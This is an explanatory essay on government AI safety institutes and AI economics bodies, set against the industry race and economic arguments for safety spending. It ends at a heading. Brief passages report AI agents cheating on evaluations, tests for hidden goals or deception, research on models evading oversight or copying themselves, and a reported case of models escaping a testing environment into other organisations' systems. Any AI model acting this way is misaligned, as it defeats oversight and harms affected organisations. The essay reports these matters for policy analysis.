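# Government research on AI safety and social disruption, compared with the industrial race in AI

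## Which public bodies study AI's risks and its effects on work

Governments study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through AI safety institutes and economic research units. The safety institutes test the most capable models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network, and research ways to reduce those risks. The economic units gather evidence on how AI is changing jobs, pay and productivity, and model what it may do later. Governments set up nearly all of these bodies after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The AI industry spends far more than they do. People call the competition in AI a race because developers and countries gain by being first to the next level of ability, which gives each a reason to cut precautions.

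An AI model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text, images or other data. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023 was a frontier model then but is far behind today's. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give a model a hundred hacking exercises and count how many it completes. They might also test its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests, by asking in many disguised ways for something it should refuse.

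Economists studying AI distinguish exposure from displacement. Exposure is how much of a job's work AI could do or assist with, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Displacement is the actual loss of jobs or tasks to AI. Translators are highly exposed, since a model can translate most documents, but whether they lose work depends on what their clients decide, who is responsible for mistakes, and whether cheap translation creates demand for more of it. An economist can estimate exposure from a list of tasks, but can measure displacement only after it happens. For the years ahead, officials use scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible futures with no probabilities attached. A finance ministry could ask what would happen to its tax revenue if a fifth of office jobs disappeared in three years, without claiming to know how likely that is.

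### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British testing body began as something close to industrial policy. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding. "Foundation model" is a common name for a large general-purpose model. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go into infrastructure and public service procurement, to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities and spread the technology through the economy. The plan also covered safety, partly because ministers thought businesses and the public would not adopt systems they did not trust.

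Within seven months the group was working only on safety. The government told the UK Parliament that it had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. In early November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute kept the safety research and evaluations, while the search for public-sector uses of AI and the effort to strengthen British capabilities stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as ordinary policy work.

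The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says the new institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden, unexpected advances in AI. The technology news site eWeek quotes its original aim of exploring "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI altogether. The institute relied on goodwill for access to models. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presents the institute as Britain's contribution to a collaboration on safety testing, which world leaders and the companies developing frontier AI had agreed at the summit.

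On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* removed topics from the institute's remit, stating that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties with the defence and intelligence agencies. In a letter to the chair of the parliamentary committee that oversees the field, Kyle (2025) explained the new name by citing chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

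Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which was largely true of its testing for dangerous abilities. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament that same month warned that risks might come "from the models themselves", although the new name suggests a focus on criminals and hostile states. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute still listed research on whether AI systems behave as intended, how to control them if they do not, and whether they could copy themselves or evade oversight. It also listed work on how society can become more resilient as AI spreads through critical sectors. The renaming removed everyday social harms from the institute's 2023 scope but kept the most extreme risks.

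In July 2026 the government broke up the science department and, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, near the prime minister, where a new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 one, drives overall strategy. AISI's current mission, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and to develop and test ways of reducing those risks. Its leadership has also changed. Jade Leung, previously chief technology officer, became vice-chair in the autumn, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) were signing as its directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

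AISI has remained a research organisation, not a regulator, and it cannot order a company to hand over a model or hold one back. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the minister appealed to developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The government promised in the same announcement to look at stronger legal protections, mostly through a bill on cyber security.

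### The American centre and its three names

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same week of November 2023. The Biden administration placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that usually works on measurement and technical standards. NIST suited the task because nobody had settled how to measure a model's dangers, but it does not license products or punish firms. The American and British institutes soon tested models together before release, and NIST still lists that joint work among the centre's publications.

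In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This was a more substantial change than the British one. NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research, a role based on what companies need. The list of new duties reprinted by SSTI, an American science and innovation policy organisation, begins with security guidelines, voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers.

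The centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026, when the federal government adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". "SI" replaced "AI" throughout its mission, but the opening duties are otherwise almost identical to those in SSTI's copy from 2025. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) treats the new term as part of an effort to shift the narrative about the technology. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find it more aspirational than accurate.

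CAISSI therefore now does mostly what Lutnick set out. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in foreign models and assesses "the state of international SI competition". It is also meant to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and to secure US dominance of international standards.

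AISI has no equivalent of those last two duties, which commit CAISI to one side in the race between countries. That is relevant to its several published reports on Chinese models, though it does not mean the measurements are wrong. Much of the centre's output concerns methods, such as a study of how AI agents cheat on evaluations and a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. The guide is open for comment until February 2027. CAISI's focus on "demonstrable" risks tilts its programme towards dangers that testers can already show, and away from the speculative ones that AISI continues to study.

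### From a Future of Work Unit to an economics institute

Governments took longer to set up bodies to study AI's effects on jobs. In Britain, the Pissarides Review, a three-year study of work and wellbeing led by the Nobel Prize-winning economist Christopher Pissarides, pushed for one. Its final report, in January 2025, called for a Future of Work Unit at the centre of government and a minister for the future of work. *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026), from the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), gives an insider's account. IFOW started and hosted the review, so it has some reason to credit itself for what followed, but what followed does closely resemble the review's proposals.

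The government launched an AI and the Future of Work Unit a year later, at the end of January 2026. According to *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* (Markson, 2026), the unit would monitor AI's effects on the economy and the labour market, give timely advice on when to introduce new policies, and lead a programme across departments to prepare the country for change. Its expert panel included members from business and trade unions. One of them, Mike Clancy of the union Prospect, worried that firms that cut junior and graduate jobs now might be short of experienced people later.

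The unit was a separate body for a little over four months. On 8 June 2026 the government set up the AI Economics Institute (AIEI), a joint research organisation of the Treasury and the science department, and folded the unit into it, along with the unit's work programme and data agreement with LinkedIn. The institute's chair is Simon Johnson, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel Prize in 2024 and was once chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) lists two functions for the institute: to build and analyse the evidence on how AI is affecting the British economy, and to develop models and scenarios that connect possible paths of the technology to economy-wide results.

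A separate UK government prospectus, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), says that most current estimates are based on exposure to AI, and that a fuller picture needs evidence on how much firms actually use it. Existing economic models depend on untested assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI, how easily it can replace workers and where those workers go next. Small changes in these assumptions can change the results substantially. The prospectus therefore calls for scenarios that vary both how fast AI spreads and how the economy adjusts.

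Companies hold much of the data that could settle these matters. More than twenty large employers, among them BT, Accenture and EDF, have agreed to share information on how they use AI at work. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a joint statement promising "close collaboration", including insights into how people use their products. These arrangements are again voluntary, and the firms supplying the evidence also have an interest in what it shows. The AIEI has one source that AISI lacks, the tax records and official surveys the state already holds. The institute is to explore with the tax authority and the statistics office which of those records and surveys researchers may use.

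The government modelled the AIEI on AISI, as a specialist team inside the state that can hire from outside. The AIEI is "not a policy-setting body", so its role is narrower than that of the Future of Work Unit, whose brief was to say when new policies were due and to run a programme across departments. Some of that coordinating role may pass to the Minister for the Future of Work, a post the government created in its July 2026 reshuffle. The reshuffle also abolished one of the AIEI's two parent departments. The government announced AISI's new home in its fact sheet but did not mention the AIEI.

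### Other countries and the network between them

Other governments copied the safety institute more readily than the economics institute, though their versions differed. CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, an early comparison by a Brussels think tank, found that the institutes worked on evaluations, common standards and international coordination, but that each country was left to interpret its own institute's purpose. The entry *Artificial intelligence safety institute* describes how several were founded, including Canada's in November 2024 and France's in January 2025. As of late 2026, only one of the bodies below belongs to an authority that can punish a developer.

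| Body | Main function | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (part of the European Commission) | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | Yes: since August 2026 the Commission can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Writes guides to evaluation and to testing by simulated attack | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Researches testing methods, including tests of whole AI systems | None |
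| South Korea AI Safety Institute | Evaluates models and researches risks | None of its own; the science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Funds and carries out safety research | None |
| France's INESIA | Coordinates existing state laboratories and the cyber security agency | None |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Links universities and other partners in research on safety tools | None |
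| Australian AI Safety Institute | Tests models and advises ministers and regulators | None |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links existing institutes and represents China abroad | None of its own; the internet regulator controls public AI services |

Europe's AI Office can legally require access to a model, while AISI and CAISI must negotiate for it. The Chinese state has strong powers over AI services, but the body that talks to foreign safety institutes does not hold them.

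Ten of these governments and their partners belong to a network that began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published by Canada's industry department, ISED, describes the members as "technical organisations" that aim to advance AI safety. They are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. India and China are not members. In December 2025 this network also dropped "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK's role as coordinator.

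The new title is clumsy but describes the work fairly well. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and finished their first guide to best practice, summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Two laboratories can get different scores for the same model because one gave it more time, better tools or a more generous marker. The guide therefore covers how to define a test's purpose, keep results comparable and draw out a model's best performance. It is non-binding advice, mainly for outside evaluators. The French institute added a paper on how to choose tests when time, staff and access are short. It recommended starting with the decision a test will inform and asking which results would change the next step.

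The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing to a shared statement of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning, chairs it. More than a hundred experts contributed, over thirty countries and international organisations back it, and AISI provides the secretariat. This second edition came out in February 2026 and covers both kinds of public research: work on misuse and loss of control, and work on the labour market. It reviews the evidence but, like the network, does not tell governments which policies to adopt.

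*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) compares the creation of these institutions to the regulation of cotton mills. Early laws to protect children in the mills achieved little because the state had no means of enforcing them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. But the factory inspectors had the legal power to enter mills, while AISI and CAISSI have experts but still depend on an invitation. The AIEI depends on companies for much of the information it most wants.

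People disagree about how much that matters and what public research can achieve while companies race. Some think independent public assessment is still worth building up. Others want governments to put capability first and let companies check their own systems. A third group thinks research of any kind will fall short unless governments limit the race itself.

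## The case for independent public assessment

Supporters of independent public assessment want governments to have their own experts, computers and data for judging AI, even though the companies that build it also study its risks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says governments "have a critical role to play" in making advanced AI safe. British ministers usually emphasize the need to understand AI. Narayan said that protecting the public "starts with understanding what we are in fact dealing with". Liz Kendall, the technology secretary in early 2026, made a similar point in a speech at Bloomberg, calling AISI and its technical expertise a "huge advantage" for Britain.

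In the United States the idea has support from both parties. On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill that would put CAISSI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law a commerce secretary can remake the centre by announcement, as Lutnick did in 2025. The committee's senior Democrat, Lofgren (2026), called the bill "critical legislation" in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup*. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, thought its $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which he later withdrew. The Republican chairman, Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that the right figure might be higher than those in his colleagues'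 amendments. The committee also gave the centre the new task of tracking AI that carries out AI research on its own.

These legislators don't think public testing will slow the industry. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* describes a similar Senate bill as a foundation for American leadership in the "global race" to develop AI. This helps explain the unanimous vote. It also means the centre could lose some supporters if a finding slowed an American company down.

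### Why companies spend too little on safety

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who cause it. If an AI model helped someone release a deadly virus, the company that made the model might go bankrupt, but it could not lose more than it owns, and everyone else would bear the remaining losses. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on safety, even if its managers are careful and have estimated the risk correctly.

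An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. It would cost the company everything it has, $100 billion, and would cost society as a whole $10 trillion, including the company's loss. Each $300 million of safety work halves that chance. The expected loss is the chance multiplied by the damage.

| Total safety spending (invented) | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected loss | Society's expected loss |
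|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| $300 million | 0.5% | $500 million | $50 billion |
| $600 million | 0.25% | $250 million | $25 billion |
| $2.1 billion | 0.008% | $8 million | $781 million |
| $2.4 billion | 0.004% | $4 million | $391 million |
| $2.7 billion | 0.002% | $2 million | $195 million |

The first $300 million saves the company $500 million, but a second $300 million would save it only $250 million. The company therefore stops after the first, with the chance of catastrophe still at 0.5%. For society, the spending is worthwhile up to $2.4 billion, eight times what the company spends, because the last $300 million of that still prevents $390 million of expected damage.

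Safety knowledge is also a public good, meaning that one developer's use of it leaves no less for the others and that it is hard to keep from them once published. Suppose a new way of testing models would cost $1 billion to invent and would cut the chance of disaster at each of five companies by half a percentage point, a reduction worth $500 million to each. No company would pay for it alone, although together they would gain $2.5 billion. Each would rather wait for another to do it. If one did invent the method but kept it secret to stay ahead of its rivals, the other four would remain as dangerous as before. A government can pay for the method and give it to everyone.

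Safety research uses computing power that a company could put to other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that must divide the same chips among safety research, capability research and paying customers. The paper quotes Anthropic, which calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool". When computing power is shared this way, more safety research delays the next model or leaves the company with less to sell today. The company bears these losses, while most of the benefit goes to others.

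None of this proves that a government should run a laboratory, since a tax or strict legal liability could also make companies take other people's losses into account. But someone has to estimate the risk before setting a tax on it, and Gan cites earlier work showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are. Good public measurements would help with both problems.

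### How much the risk could justify spending

The best-known attempt to quantify this is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the chance that AI kills everyone. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and spending during that period lowers it. Survivors enjoy the rest of their lives, and in the main version of the model people give no weight to future generations.

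The model depends on the value of a statistical life, the sum that a large group would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. American agencies use a value of about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year of American GDP per person, to avoid a 1% chance of dying. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

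The best level of spending follows from a short formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of GDP to spend each year on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk itself. V is the value of a person's remaining life divided by one year's consumption, about 180, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries cautious values, with η at 0.01 and δ at 1%. Multiplying η, δ and V gives 1.8%, so spending nearly 2% of GDP would be justified even if the risk responded only weakly to spending.

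The full model gives annual spending of 15.8% of GDP. Its baseline risk is 1%. Jones assumes that half of this risk cannot be removed at any level of spending, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Changing one assumption at a time alters the result greatly.

| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
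| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable, instead of 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, instead of 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years, instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation as large as today's | 29.5% |

More effective spending can raise the best amount to spend, but it can also lower it, because less money is needed to reduce the risk. If the work is ineffective enough, the best amount is zero. In Jones's test, spending is worthwhile when the product of three numbers is above 1. These are the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the work were five times less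 effective, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. It would also be zero if the original risk were 0.1%.

Nobody knows the true values of the inputs, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The average result was 8.1% of GDP. About a third of the runs gave zero, and 65% gave at least 1%, which in the United States is more than $310 billion a year. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

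The weak point is the effectiveness of safety spending, η. Raising it from 0.01 to about 0.275 accounts for most of the difference between the cautious 1.8% and the baseline 15.8%, and Jones chose the assumption behind the higher value without data on what safety spending achieves. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also criticizes models like this one for assuming that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, and for leaving out the incentives it might have to help them.

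*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds that avoiding the danger would be worth giving up at least 10% of consumption every year, even using risk estimates from the low end of expert opinion. *Longtermism's Limited Role* (Shulman and Thornley) argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending against catastrophes. If so, a government can act for its current voters without having to persuade them to make extreme sacrifices for people who may live thousands of years from now.

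A public testing centre would cost a tiny fraction of any of these sums, so the case for one holds even if Jones is wrong by a factor of a hundred. It would also produce evidence on how large the risk is and whether the available precautions work, the two factors that most affect his answer. There is also a reason to start early. In Gan's model, a developer should do more of its safety work near the beginning, because the knowledge gained then reduces the danger at every later stage.

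### Why the assessor should be public

A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result, since a bad one may delay a release that has cost billions. It also chooses which tests to run and how much effort to put into them. Companies do sometimes act on unwelcome findings. In 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 after tests could not rule out that it would help novices make biological weapons. But outsiders cannot know how often a company finds a similar result and decides it is tolerable. In July 2026 Obernolte proposed another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits of the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

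A private auditor could provide that kind of independence, but it couldn't as easily get the classified information that some tests require. To judge whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is dangerous, a tester needs to know which parts of it are correct, and governments can't share that knowledge with a software company. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AISI works with Britain's national security community as well as with the companies.

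The state has a similar advantage in studying jobs. An AI company can see what people ask its product to do, but not whether an employer then stops hiring. The tax authority has payroll and earnings records but doesn't know which firms have started using AI. A public body such as the AIEI could combine these data, and official surveys would cover workers who never use the product themselves but whose employers do.

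Governments need early warning of disruption because designing a retraining scheme or changing the benefits system can take years, while a person who has lost a job needs help within weeks. IFOW's *DSIT Announcement* (2026) quotes its co-director Anna Thomas, who says the Pissarides Review recommended a dedicated unit because the complexity and pace of technological change "vary hugely and can be hidden". A national employment figure could look healthy while one town or profession was in trouble. Narayan has promised that the government will "never leave working people to bear the cost of this change", and it can hardly keep that promise without knowing which workers are being harmed. Roll Call reports that in the United States, a draft AI law from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also includes monitoring of AI's effects on the workforce.

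### A plan for a larger American centre

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* is the most detailed design for what supporters want in the United States. The memo, by a policy fellow, proposes expanding CAISSI into a much larger body called "CAISI+", after the centre's name at the time. The body would stay in the Commerce Department and have 80 to 150 technical staff. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Even the highest annual cost is about 0.0005% of American GDP, or one two-thousandth of the lowest sum that Jones suggests.

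The centre would test models for dangerous abilities and for hidden goals or deception, do basic research on making AI reliable, and handle emergencies. By law, its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the President and the National Security Council, and could call emergency meetings and put warnings into the President's daily intelligence briefing. According to the memo, self-reporting and occasional consultations with industry "cannot fulfill" this role when national security is at stake. A finding that has to pass through a measurement agency and then a trade department might arrive too late.

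Much of the setup work would go into a secure computing facility. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. Other tests use secret material, such as data on the design of nuclear weapons. The memo therefore recommends a site that is cut off from outside networks and secure enough to resist hackers working for a hostile state. According to the memo, no existing data centre or AI laboratory meets that standard. Without such a site, the government could not safely hold the models it most needs to examine. The site would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, while the company xAI had a cluster of 200,000.

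The plan is cautious about legal powers. It recommends that the White House study whether the centre needs a right of access to models, or the power to demand evidence after an accident, as plane-crash investigators can. The federation also argues that the centre would benefit the industry, because one disaster could set back AI as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island set back nuclear power in America. The memo aimed for full capacity by early 2027, but the House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a far smaller centre.

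### Talent and the official blessing

AISI is some evidence that a public body can keep up with companies that pay much more, which critics doubt. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that AISI has attracted top technical people despite lower salaries, found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and built testing tools that safety organisations elsewhere now use. It has more than a hundred technical experts. An assessor also needs fewer people than a developer, since finding a fault in a model takes much less work than building the model.

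The American centre is in a weaker position. A software trade association quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee says AISI has ten times as many staff as CAISI, and Obernolte's bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre can hire. The Federation of American Scientists recommends faster hiring, higher pay grades and retention bonuses. Those would help, but staff also need access to the models they are meant to test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI's early access to models, which depends on the companies' goodwill, has been under threat.

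Another worry is that public testing will make unsafe products look approved. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have had access to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable before their release, and that this access had been used to identify risks. A listener could easily conclude that the government had found the models safe, but identifying a risk doesn't remove it. Testers with limited time can also find one danger without being able to rule out others.

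Supporters reply that an assessor can report what it tested and what it found without certifying anything, and that without one the public would have only the company's word. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reports the view of the minister responsible for AI that testing is not enough and that countries must also build up their defences. These points answer the objection only if the public learns the limits of a test along with its result, and a company advertising its new model has little reason to mention them. As a partial safeguard, the federation's plan would have Congress's auditors review the centre after three years and the National Academies judge the quality of its science.

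## The case for putting capability first and letting companies check themselves

The fullest official statement of this view is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". Three of President Trump's senior officials signed its introduction. They compare the contest to the space race and expect whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's technical standards and gain both economically and militarily. "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage," they wrote. The plan leaves innovation to private companies, while the government is to speed up permits for data centres, remove regulations that slow AI down and keep federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules.

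Howard Lutnick had already applied this thinking when he remade the American testing centre in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

The Action Plan supports more safety research than its title suggests. The White House admitted that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer. It proposed a programme, led by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to study how models work internally, how to control them and how to make them harder to trick. It also called for more evaluations and for meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could compare methods. So people who put capability first can still want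 safety research. They disagree with supporters of public assessment mainly about who should be in charge of it and how much delay it is worth.

They have four arguments, and it is possible to accept one and reject the rest.

### A rival's lead as the greater danger

Trump describes the AI race as a contest with China that will have a winner and a loser and no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The military version of this argument is the strongest. In May 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, agreed with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks (White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*). If AI becomes important enough in war, a country with the second-best models could be in danger however carefully it has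 tested them.

This argument depends on how much harm a serious AI accident would do compared with falling behind a rival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moving cautiously cuts the chance of an accident from 3% to 1% but raises the chance of falling behind from 20% to 40%. Speed then adds two percentage points of accident risk and removes twenty points of the risk of falling behind, so it is the better choice if falling behind would do more than a tenth as much harm as the accident. Someone who expects the accident to be a bad week of cyberattacks will choose speed, but someone who thinks it could kill everyone probably won't. The case for speed is stronger if the rival is careless, because its lead would also make an accident more likely.

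The twenty points is the doubtful number, since many precautions take little time. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House and four companies reviewed a scheme that lets companies give the government up to 30 days with a model before its release. A month's delay would decide the race only if it were very close. Trump says America is "leading by a lot", and if he is right, it has time for that delay.

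Speed also helps less if the rival can steal the results. The Action Plan acknowledges this and calls for protection against theft, a precaution that itself takes time and money.

### The time a lead buys

Some company leaders want to win for a different reason. A large lead would let them spend months testing a model without being overtaken, which they couldn't do if they were level with their rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, yet he also wants to "win safely". OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September 2026 that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which is one example of a leading company choosing to wait.

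A developer's lead shrinks each time it delays a model for extra testing. Suppose a developer is eight months ahead and spends two extra months testing each new model. A rival that skips those tests gains two months each time and draws level after four models. (A rival that mostly copies the leader would catch up more slowly, because the leader's delays hold it back too.) A lead therefore gives a developer time for a few pauses before the most dangerous steps, but not for permanent caution unless the rival is cautious as well.

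I think the bigger difficulty is that a country's lead doesn't belong to any one company.

America's lead over China gives OpenAI no spare time if Google is a few weeks behind it. The American companies would have to slow down together to use the national lead for testing. That would take an agreement or a rule, and the administration doesn't want a rule. Trump also treats the lead as a reason not to bargain abroad. America and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Rugaber and colleagues quote him explaining why he wanted little more: "Why would I want to do anything?"

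### Better models as better defences

A model that is good at finding software flaws can find them for the owner before an attacker does, and one that reads code well can check the work of other models. Holding back capability would therefore also hold back these tools. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that developers are "also creating technologies to advance the safety of AI".

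Companies also have a commercial reason to make models safe. The Action Plan lists distrust among the reasons hospitals and other large organisations adopt AI slowly, and argues that the armed forces can't make full use of systems whose behaviour they can't predict. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Huang as saying, "Safety is how trust is earned." This is a good reason to expect companies to fix faults that their customers notice, but a weaker reason to expect them to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers.

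Attackers can use the same skills, which weakens the argument about defences. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, while a hospital or water company has to find and repair every flaw, often in old systems that it can't easily switch off. Defenders benefit most if they get a powerful model some time before everyone else, which means delaying its general release.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a testing environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. The models' abilities made these accidents possible, though better models may well help to prevent similar ones.

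### Rules written too early

Vice President JD Vance made the case against early regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, in remarks that the Action Plan quotes. He said onerous rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". A new competitor may not be able to afford the department of lawyers that a large company can hire to deal with a complicated law.

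Rules can also go out of date quickly. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles and proposed laws in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. If Congress had passed those proposals, developers might now be obeying rules designed for much weaker systems. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, prefers to regulate AI sector by sector, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. A medical regulator, for example, would oversee medical AI using laws and expertise it already has.

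This argument is strong against writing detailed technical requirements into law, but much weaker against requiring developers to let experts test their models, since the experts can change the tests every month. Regulation by sector also leaves a gap, because a general-purpose model that helps someone make a virus isn't a medical or financial product. A law could apply only to the largest developers, which would address Vance's worry about incumbents.

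Companies that avoid federal rules may still face others. States are passing their own AI laws, and OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over a hacking incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball reports that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If judges end up setting standards through lawsuits over individual accidents, those standards could be less predictable than a statute.

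The other half of the argument is that if AI makes the country richer, the government will have more money to help people who lose their jobs. One extra percentage point of growth would add about $310 billion to American output in its first year. If the federal government collected 17% of that in tax, it would have about $53 billion more to spend. Slower growth would leave less for everyone, including the people whom slower adoption had protected.

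But Congress would still have to spend the money on the people who need it. Rugaber and colleagues note that investment in data centres has lifted the economy and the stock market, which has mostly helped higher-income Americans' investments. The Action Plan promises that AI will complement people's work and not replace it, yet it also calls for rapid retraining for workers displaced by AI, paid for from existing discretionary funds "where appropriate". Even this argument for growth leaves plenty of work for public researchers. The plan's proposed AI Workforce Research Hub, in the Department of Labor, would study AI's effects on jobs and plan for a range of scenarios, much as Britain's AIEI is meant to do.

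### Why companies would do the checking

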